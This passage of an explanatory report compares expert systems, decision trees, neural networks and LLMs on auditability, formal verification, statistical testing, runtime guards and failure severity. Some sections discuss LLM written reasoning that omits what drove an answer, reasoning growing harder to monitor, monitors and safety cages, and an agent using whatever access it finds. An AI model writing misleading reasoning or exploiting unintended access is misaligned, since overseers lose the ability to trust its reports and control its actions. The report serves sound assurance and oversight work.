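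| Random forest | Can be very low | Sometimes thousands of trees, each with up to thousands of nodes |
| Neural network | Very low | Highly non-linear, with many inputs |

The ICO gives a reason for each grade but no data or citations, so the table is expert judgement, like the chart. The table is more useful than the chart because many of its grades come with conditions, mostly about size. It also undermines one step of the customary order. Decision trees and random forests both count as simple machine learning, but the ICO places trees near the top and says forests may be as opaque as neural networks. A hospital that replaces a neural network with a random forest to get an auditable checker may therefore gain almost nothing.

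Neither ranking includes handwritten expert systems or LLMs, the two ends of the order people usually want to defend. The rule lists in the ICO table are learned from data, but the table's remarks about their length should apply equally to handwritten rules, because a reader has the same text to read either way.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The DARPA chart shows a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. If that trade-off holds, a hospital that insists on a readable checker will miss more dangers. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it is a myth that the trade-off must exist. She objects that the chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on a dataset. She also asks which algorithms a real version would compare, since it would be unfair to judge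 interpretable models by comparing a tree-building method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Rudin writes that on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age, diagnosis and the number of previous admissions, deep networks and boosted trees often perform no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretability led to larger gains in accuracy, because researchers could read the results, notice errors in the data and correct them. The most accurate models in the end were simple ones with few inputs.

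Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. She compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

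CORELS finds such rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because the number of possible lists is astronomical, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

People also make more mistakes when a tool needs more inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, chance of containing at least one error. For a form with three entries, the chance is about 3%. A defendant can also check three facts about himself far more easily than 130, which makes the short model easier to contest.

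Rudin also argues against keeping a black box and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model always agreed with the black box, it could be used instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models work the same way. Suppose a black box uses age and criminal record but not race. Because all three are correlated, an explanatory model could reproduce most of its predictions from race and attribute a man's high-risk classification to his being black. A judge or defendant who relied on that explanation would be arguing about a factor the black box did not use.

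Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs. She accepts that deep learning greatly improves computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models too. She has never come across a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box, but this is one researcher's experience, mostly in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance. The hospital can't infer from it whether a readable model could match an LLM at interpreting doctors' notes. She also concedes that good interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build.

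Other advocates of readable models do not go as far. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues start from the opposite observation, that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than boosted trees and neural networks. Their solution was a better readable model. Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that it often matches the accuracy of complex models. The two positions are compatible if the size of the trade-off between readability and accuracy depends on which readable methods have been tried. Rudin's weaker policy proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

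### The pneumonia model

The standard example of what a readable model can reveal comes from a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. A neural network did well on the test data. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana's account of the project, a less accurate rule-based model trained on the same data produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

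The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthmatic patients very high-risk, treated them aggressively and often put them straight into intensive care. This treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The model captured the lower death rate but not its cause. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

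Caruana argued that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but that nobody could see it there. Testers could find it by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if they already suspected asthma. Caruana worried more about harmful patterns that the rule-based model had missed and that nobody would think to test for. With a readable model, people can find patterns they weren't looking for.

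The later model of Caruana and colleagues is a generalized additive model. It works like the surgical-ward regression, except that a curve replaces each weight:

log-odds of death = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a graph a doctor can inspect, and the model may add a few terms for pairs of inputs. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) reports that, in the graphs for the pneumonia data, histories of chest pain and heart disease also seemed to lower the risk, as did an obstructed airway. The graphs also showed sudden jumps at round-numbered ages, which almost always reflected human habits or policies. Because each curve is separate, someone with relevant knowledge can edit it. Caruana corrected odd behaviour above age 100 by allowing the curve to move in only one direction.

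He also points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know which patients will die under the care they actually receive. The same curve is dangerous if a doctor uses it to decide who should receive that care. Reading the model reveals the pattern, but only someone who knows medicine and the model's purpose can tell whether it is an error. The pneumonia case is good evidence that readable models make hidden faults easier to find, but it is a single case, and the team needed doctors to explain what they had found.

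### When a readable technique gives an unreadable model

Lipton objects to the claim that some techniques are interpretable by nature. He separates three things people may mean by it:

- A person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time.
- Each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- The training procedure is well understood, for instance because one can prove that it always arrives at a single solution.

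Linear models are clearly more transparent than deep networks only in their training procedure. No one can work through a linear model with 10,000 inputs, and when the inputs are heavily processed, the model's parts lose their intuitive meaning. Lipton notes that linear models often need such processing to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can take raw data. He concludes that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

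People can trace a single decision through a decision tree even when the whole tree is too large to understand. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions of every patient has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, end points. An investigator can follow one patient's path in a minute, but no committee could review them all. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technologies into classes for safety engineering, makes a similar point. Clause 8.3 of the edition that India adopted, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), warns that decision trees and other systems with a reputation for being explainable "quickly reach a complexity that defies understanding" in real applications. It recommends methods that reduce a large tree, or a collection of trees, to something an expert can review.

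Small models can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in those groups are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so without those inputs the vaccine may appear to cause flu. The surgical-ward regression's weight of 2.2 for opioids needs the same caution, because patients who take opioids may have had bigger operations, and the weight would then partly measure the effect of the operation.

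These objections weaken the usual ranking but do not reverse it. A rule set or decision tree can be small enough to read, while a useful deep network almost never is. However, this advantage depends on the model being small, and it gradually shrinks as a hospital adds rules, branches or inputs.

### Do clear models help people catch errors?

Readable models would be safer in daily use if they helped people notice mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression. The regression had two inputs for some participants and eight for others, and within each group some saw the weights while others saw only the prediction. All versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment,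 so any difference in behaviour came from how the model looked.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged 12 apartments. A control group had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. As the researchers expected, those who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions best. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although the model was more accurate than they were.

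The last apartment tested whether people would catch a serious mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

The other two experiments suggest an explanation. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they met the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the final experiment, some participants saw a note that certain apartments were unusual, and among them, seeing the weights made almost no difference to how well they corrected the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked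 the unusual number of bathrooms.

The evidence about mistakes comes largely from that one invented apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's in the first two experiments, though people who saw them made less accurate final estimates. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a pharmacist might read a model more carefully. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a clear model makes its users more alert. A hospital would do better to ask the pharmacist for an opinion before showing the checker's output, or to flag unusual patients on the screen.

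The findings are weaker evidence about auditors, who have more time and a different job. Someone with time to study "$350,000 per bathroom" can work out which apartments the model will overprice before anyone uses it. The pneumonia team noticed the asthma rule while they were still training models and asked the doctors about it at their next project meeting.

### What an auditor can learn from an LLM

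Auditors cannot read an LLM's weights like a list of rules, so they rely on two partial substitutes. One is interpretability research, which examines the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes a text. For example, researchers can train a small classifier to tell from these numbers whether the doctor's notes mention asthma. If it succeeds, the network contains that information but may not use it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers alter the numbers that seem to represent asthma and check whether the warning changes. This gives evidence about cause, but only for one concept in one kind of text, and falls far short of a complete list of what influences the LLM's warnings.

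The other substitute is the step-by-step reasoning that many LLMs write out before they answer. A pharmacist can read it without special tools. It might state that the patient has severe asthma, that the new drug is a beta-blocker and that beta-blockers can narrow the airways, and end with a warning. This looks better than a rule trace because it is in plain language and concerns the individual patient. It is also part of the calculation, since the LLM computes each new token from the text so far, including its own reasoning.

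The written steps may still differ from the computation that determined the answer. The network does a long, unwritten calculation before producing each token, and that calculation may already favour one answer before the written reasoning begins. Training doesn't guarantee that the two match. An LLM first learns to produce text like the explanations people write, and later training usually rewards good answers rather than accurate reports of how it reached them. Lipton described the same problem in 2016 in a system that chose actions with one model and explained them with another. The second model learned to imitate human players' explanations, so its explanations could be plausible without describing how the first model chose.

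An LLM's written reasoning can be fluent and relevant but leave out something that changed the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave LLMs example questions in which the correct option was always A. The LLMs then tended to choose A for new questions as well, and wrote reasoning that supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. These were early models, and the result doesn't show how often the reasoning of later ones is misleading.

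Refuting an LLM's stated reason may not affect the decision if the answer depended on something else, however easy the reason looks to contest. This is a serious weakness for a patient who wants to object. An auditor can test a stated reason by removing the asthma from the notes, running the LLM again several times and checking whether the warning disappears. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also cautions that a system may provide clear and coherent information about its decisions that is inaccurate or incomplete.

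In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship LLM, had become harder to monitor, which makes this kind of evidence less dependable for that model. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such a problem in its own product, so the statement deserves weight, although it concerns a single model. Auditability can therefore get worse from one version of an LLM to the next. A hospital that has checked how well an LLM's written reasoning reflects its behaviour would have to repeat the check after every update.

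LLMs therefore rank at the bottom, with other large neural networks, for how easily people can read the model itself. Unlike an image classifier or a random forest, they also produce written reasoning, which investigators should treat as a source of leads to test.

### Who is allowed to look

All of these methods depend on what the system's owner lets an auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. With white-box access, auditors can examine all the weights and internal calculations and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation, source code and the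 developer's own test results.

A pharmacist can check every entry in the drug-pair table with black-box access alone, but auditors can test an LLM on only some inputs, so their choice of tests affects what they find. The interpretability research described above requires access to the model's internal calculations. Casper and colleagues reported that, as far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mainly used black-box access, with limited documentation. Developers fear that wider access would leak their models, but they could let auditors run any test through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or have them work in a secure room under legal obligations.

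A system's auditability can depend more on who owns it than on its technique. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin judges from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it. As long as the formula is secret, a defendant cannot check it. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight LLM such as Qwen3-235B and examine every weight, but auditors will understand little of what they find, and the training data isn't necessarily released with the weights.

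## Testing, proof and safeguards

Access to a system's records and weights helps an auditor explain a failure, but a hospital wants evidence before it uses the system on patients. Verification means showing by proof, analysis or testing that a system meets a stated requirement. How much verification can show depends partly on the technique, but also on the system's inputs and whether anyone can write the requirement down.

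### Checking every case

A rule-based checker that asks 30 yes-or-no questions about a patient can receive 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, combinations of answers. A computer that tests a million a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. No pharmacist could review a billion results, so someone has to give the computer a requirement to check them against, such as "if the patient has severe asthma and the new drug is a beta-blocker, the program raises an alert". If the computer finds no exception, the requirement holds for every patient the questions can describe, which amounts to a proof.

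Each extra question doubles the work, and with 60 questions the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. Engineers avoid this by checking cases in groups. If a rule depends only on whether a kidney measurement is below 30, one check covers every value below 30. A computer can also easily check the decision tree with about a million end points, because each end point covers a group of cases.

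None of this depends on how the program was made. The surgical-ward regression takes a patient's age and four yes-or-no facts. Ages 18 to 100 give 1,328 possible patients, few enough to list in a spreadsheet. A neural network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has the same billion cases as the rule-based checker, and a computer can run all of them too. Much of expert systems' reputation for being checkable comes from their usually having few, tidy inputs.

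Images and free text have too many possible inputs to check every one. A small digit image of 784 pixels with 256 shades each can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, and a doctor's note of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰. A system of handwritten rules would have just as many possible inputs if it had to read images or notes.

### Proof needs a written requirement

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without listing them. In the surgical-ward regression, the weight on age is positive, so the calculated risk rises with age for every possible patient, and the proof takes one line. Proofs about large collections of decision trees take much more computing. Kantchelian and colleagues calculated the smallest change to an image that would flip a tree-based classifier's decision, and proved that no smaller change would.

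A proof also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what makes a picture show a pedestrian. If someone could, engineers would program that definition instead of training a network on examples. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) puts the lack of a prior specification first in its list of verification problems.

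Researchers therefore prove partial requirements. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part, along with three kinds of requirement. Small changes in the sensor readings must not move the estimate much, certain changes must move it in the right direction, and for some ranges of readings the estimate must fall within an expected range. These requirements are worth proving, but they leave a great deal out. For example, robustness to small changes does not show that a network is accurate, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

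Handwritten rules have a milder form of this problem. One can prove that a program raises an alert for exactly the drug pairs on the US panel's list, but the proof doesn't show that the panel chose the right pairs.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had focused on a lookup table that links sensor measurements to advice. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which worried people because certified aircraft computers may not have that much memory. Engineers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together they take up less than three megabytes.

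Each network receives five numbers, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn), and the one with the lowest score is selected. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They considered this insufficient because the networks' inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between any two tested points.

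Their method relies on the simple form of the networks' units. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, x), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a tiny network with two such units that computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

If x is positive, the second unit gives zero and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit gives zero and again y = x. These two cases are enough to prove that the output equals the input for every number.

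An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Within each combination the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids checking every combination. It uses simplex to search for an input that breaks the requirement, and temporarily allows the ReLUs' values to be inconsistent with max(0, x). It then repairs the ReLUs one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the same ReLU repeatedly needs repair. Each split narrows the possible values of the other ReLUs, and splitting about 10% of them was often enough to settle the rest. If the search exhausts every case without finding an input that breaks the requirement, the requirement holds.

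Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements:

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 each | Proved for all |
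| Six requirements about consistent advice in particular regions | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 false, 1 no answer in time |

A fault in the requirement caused the 35 failures. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable even when the intruder was far away. The other failure was a real error in a network, for which Reluplex found an input where the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

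These results are impressive, but they do not prove that aircraft will not collide. The requirements concern the advice, and someone would still have to show that following it keeps the aircraft apart. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, so its answers are not completely guaranteed, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. ACAS Xu was also a favourable case, because each network has only five inputs, all with physical meanings, and the table already showed roughly the right answers. An LLM that reads doctors' notes has none of these advantages.

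### How large a network can be verified?

Developers of verification tools test them against each other every year. In the 2025 round, one of the smaller networks, an ACAS Xu network, had about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, had 138 million (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools were tried on a network that large, but this is weak evidence of how much they could prove about it. The questions about VGGNet16 ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a proof about one pixel covers very little of what a user would want to know.

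LLMs are transformers, which use more complicated arithmetic than the ReLU networks of ACAS Xu. One 2025 verification benchmark consisted of two image-classifying transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify, and the two models classified only 60% and 62% of ordinary images correctly. The open-weight LLM Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGGNet16.

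The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, applies verification to a small text classifier, not an LLM. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a medical question or not. The tools try to prove that this network gives the same answer for every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The proof starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the language model that produced them, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems.

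Verification tools can have bugs too. Under the 2025 competition's strict scoring, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a required counterexample, 62 times in all. SobolBox, which works by sampling and whose verdicts are not offered as proofs, accounted for 55 of these. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had no such failures and settled 2,575 questions in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The organisers also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a requirement on one computer but not on another.

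In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) changed the rules for such borderline cases, but noted that a verdict very close to the boundary can still depend on numerical details. They describe neural network verification as an open problem, in contrast to the successful record for traditionally designed systems. VGGNet16 and ACAS Xu were still among the benchmarks in 2026.

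Proof therefore supports the customary order better than predictability did. Tools can prove useful facts about small rule sets, regressions and trees with ordinary effort, and about small neural networks with specialised effort. They can prove hardly anything about LLMs yet, because LLMs are too large and nobody has a specification for a good answer. Size matters a great deal, as it did for readability. A proof about a 13,000-parameter network may be easier than one about thousands of interacting rules, and engineers would have had to keep redoing any proof about XCON, because half its rules changed every year.

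### What failure-free tests can show

Testing needs neither a readable model nor a complete specification, as long as someone can tell whether each output is acceptable. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases and testers draw N cases at random. The probability that it passes them all is (1 − p)ᴺ. If the testers want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, they need a run so long that a system with failure rate p would pass it at most 5% of the time:

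(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that a prescription checker fails on fewer than one case in 10,000. If one case fails, the hospital needs about 47,000 cases in total.

The number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that engineers of critical computer-controlled systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free tests, or 95 years at one test per second. Engineers reach such levels for conventional systems by combining test results with a nearly complete understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible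 for machine learning, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are opaque.

The formula has no term for the technique, so 30,000 tests without a failure provide the same evidence for an expert system as for an LLM. The expert system's advantage is that its builders can offer other evidence too. If a pharmacist has read every rule and a computer has checked the rules for conflicts, the case for the system's safety no longer depends on the tests alone.

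### Driving as an example

Suppose a developer wants to show that its driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. US roads have roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile, and the cars would have to drive 3/p, or about 275 million miles, without a death.

For years, 275 million miles looked like a purely theoretical number. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven just over 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. But the mileage alone doesn't complete the argument, because the formula for deaths requires miles without a death, and Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

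For more common harms the evidence is already strong:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Los Angeles had no such crashes in 67 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/67, or 0.045 per million miles, at 95% confidence. The human benchmark there is 0.15.

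These are Waymo's own figures, but they draw on crash reports that US law requires and that outsiders can check. Waymo adjusted the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and for injury crashes that people never report to the police. It didn't correct for unreported crashes in the serious-injury benchmark, which if anything favours the human drivers. Analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore don't show how the cars would perform on an unfamiliar country road.

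Waymo's software relies heavily on deep learning, which the usual ranking places near the dangerous end. Its record shows that strong statistical evidence of safety is possible for such a system, but nearly all of that evidence came from carrying passengers. Waymo could not have collected 275 million miles of data before its first ride, and a new technique in a new job will likewise start without such a record. Waymo treats the crash data as retrospective confirmation and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready.

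### What the 3/p rule assumes

The rule assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition calls this a key assumption of statistical evaluation, and distribution shift violates it. For example, thirty thousand error-free prescriptions from a skin clinic are weak evidence of how often the system would make errors in a cardiac ward.

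It also assumes that the cases are independent. If the same 300 patients account for all 30,000 prescriptions, the hospital has much less evidence than 30,000 independent cases would provide. The system also has to stay the same throughout, so a new version of the model in principle resets the count to zero. Version changes likewise weaken the case for adding up a fleet's miles over several years. Finally, testers have to notice every failure, which is easy when an airbag deploys but hard when a system misses a drug interaction, because the harm may look like an ordinary decline in a sick patient.

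Failure rates measured on random prompts don't hold against attackers. A failure that occurs once in a billion random prompts can occur every time once someone finds the prompt that triggers it. LLMs that accept prompts from anyone are the most exposed, but people who know a fixed rule's threshold can also deliberately exploit it.

Random sampling also wastes effort on easy cases. The technical report suggests including rare but severe events more often, in proportion to their risk. A hospital might make a tenth of its test cases anticoagulant prescriptions for patients with kidney failure, even if these are only one in a thousand prescriptions on its wards. It would then have to reweight the results to match the real frequencies before reporting an overall failure rate.

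### Backups, limits and votes

Engineers can also design a system to cope when one of its components fails. A guard is a separate component that checks, limits or overrides another component's output. Under Clause 10 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI. The clause describes three patterns, which designers can combine.

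In the backup pattern, a monitor checks for signs of trouble and either switches control to a simpler system built without AI or turns the power off. The monitor may examine the inputs, the outputs or the network's internal activity. Inputs are hard to judge when there are many variables, because a combination of values can be unlike anything in the training data even if each value is within its normal range. The network's confidence is a poor guide, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The backup must also have time to work. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a monitor that reacts only when an obstacle is 10 metres ahead cannot stop the car in time.

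In the supervision pattern, sometimes called a safety cage, a conventional program calculates a safe range and the AI may choose only within it. For example, a learned dosing model could propose any dose up to the maximum in the hospital's guidelines. The limits are difficult to set, because dangerous outputs get through if they are too loose, and the AI adds little if they are so tight that the system behaves like the limiter alone.

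Redundancy means that several models do the same job and a vote or average decides. If three models each err on 1% of cases, independently of one another, two or more of them err together on

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

of cases, or about 3 in 10,000. If they all err on the same cases, the vote achieves nothing and the rate stays at 1%. The technical report therefore recommends diversity, for instance different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware.

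Bloomfield and Rushby make the general case for guards. They argue that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible, because people can't understand them well enough, and should base assurance on simpler components around them, which engineers can build and check by established methods. This can provide strong assurance for the whole system while assuming little about the AI. They contrast this approach with efforts to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and testing. They see merit in both and expect real systems to fall between the two, but they regard current proposals for AI with built-in guarantees as speculative.

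Bloomfield and Rushby's argument depends on having a clear safety requirement, because a guard has to detect an error to stop it. The argument also barely covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous, which they themselves consider common in complex systems. And some systems have no safe state to fall back on, such as an aircraft in flight, which can't simply stop as a train can.

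### When the guard and the model fail together

The value of a guard comes down to one multiplication:

P(harmful output) = P(model errs) × P(guard misses it, given that the model erred)

If a model errs on 1 case in 100 and the guard misses 1 in 50 of those errors, 1 case in 5,000 still produces a harmful output. But if both fail on the same difficult cases, such as patients with incomplete records, the guard might miss half of the model's errors. Then 1 case in 200 produces a harmful output, which is 25 times as many.

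This difference can determine which technique is safer. Compared with an unguarded expert system that errs on 1 case in 1,000, the guarded model is five times safer if its guard misses 1 error in 50, but five times more dangerous if it misses half. A fair comparison would give the expert system a guard too, but a second rule-based program built from the same drug lists would have the same gaps and catch almost nothing. An LLM and a drug-pair table may share fewer gaps than two tables do, so the LLM could gain more from a guard.

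Even an effective guard can block correct outputs. If this guard blocks 2% of them, then in 10,000 cases it catches 98 of the 100 errors and blocks 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. About two-thirds of its alarms are false, and staff who see that many false alarms may start to override them, as clinicians do with South Korea's prescription alerts.

When a guard's failures may be correlated with the model's, testing the guard on the model's real errors takes as many cases as testing the whole system. By the 3/p rule, the guard must catch 150 real errors without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 50. If the model makes one error per 100 cases, collecting those errors takes 15,000 cases, the same number needed to show directly that the whole system fails less than once in 5,000. Testers could insert artificial errors to save time, but those may be easier to catch than the model's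 real errors. A guard saves work mainly when it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it stops every error of a certain kind, such as a dose above the maximum.

### Outputs that no simple guard can judge

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard often needs to perceive its surroundings, which usually takes machine learning. A conventional program can calculate whether a driverless car has room to stop, but only from a list of nearby objects. If a neural network compiles the list and leaves out a pedestrian, the program will wrongly conclude that the road is clear, even though its calculation is correct. Engineers can add a radar or a differently trained network, which helps to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the first layer of guards may use AI, as long as simpler or different systems guard that layer and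 the last layer consists of conventional components.

Free text causes similar trouble. When an LLM summarises a patient's notes, a short program can check that every drug in the summary exists and that every dose is within limits. The program can't detect that the summary has left out the patient's asthma, because that would require understanding the notes. A second LLM could check the summary against the notes, but if it was trained on much the same text as the first, it may miss the same things.

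How easy it is to guard against an LLM's errors depends on the task. If it drafts a nursing rota, a few lines of code can confirm that every shift has enough staff and that nobody works two shifts in a row. If it summarises a long medical record, the only dependable check may be for someone to read the record, which is the work the hospital wanted the LLM to save.

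## How much harm a failure can do

Tests and guards lower the probability of a harmful failure, but risk also depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose a chemical plant uses an expert system to open and close a reactor's cooling valves, and nobody approves each change. A hospital uses an LLM only to draft discharge letters, which a doctor reads before signing. The expert system may fail far less often than the LLM, but one failure could release toxic gas over a town, while a bad letter usually takes the doctor a few minutes to correct.

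The severity of a failure depends largely on how wide a range of tasks the system can do, what actions it is allowed to take without approval, how many people it reaches and how useful it is to someone who means harm. Some of these factors depend on the technique and others on the people who deploy the system.

### Range of tasks

The reactor program can do only what its rules describe. If its builders wrote no rule for sending email, no fault will make it send any. It can fail only by setting valves wrongly, and engineers can list these failures before they switch it on.

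An LLM gets its range of abilities from training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Nobody programs these tasks individually. A network that learns to continue medical textbooks, computer code and business letters picks up some medicine, programming and correspondence. The hospital's LLM can therefore probably write computer programs. The hospital can limit access to a form that accepts only patient notes, but the ability to program remains in the model's weights.

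A system's range therefore depends mainly on the technique, or more exactly on how much varied material the model learned from. Deep learning alone does not give a system wide range, since the network that predicts deaths in hospital can only return a probability. Some systems other than LLMs also have wide range. Bengio and colleagues count image generators as general-purpose AI, and even AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt it to several tasks.

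### Actions without approval

On this factor, the expert system is more dangerous than the LLM because it acts on its own and the LLM doesn't. The plant and the hospital chose these arrangements. The plant could instead make an operator confirm each valve change, and the hospital could let its LLM send letters, book appointments and change prescriptions. Software that calls an LLM repeatedly and lets it use tools for tasks like these is called an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier than other AI systems because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

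The technique still affects what a system can do with the access it has. If someone connects the reactor program to the internet by mistake, the program won't use the connection, because it has no rule for doing so. An LLM agent that can run commands may write a program to use whatever access it finds. A mistake in the network settings that is harmless with the reactor program can therefore be serious with the agent.

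But handwritten code isn't always confined to its intended surroundings. The Morris worm of 1988 contained no AI, but it spread across thousands of computers and overloaded many of them because it copied itself far more often than its author intended.

### Number of people and copies

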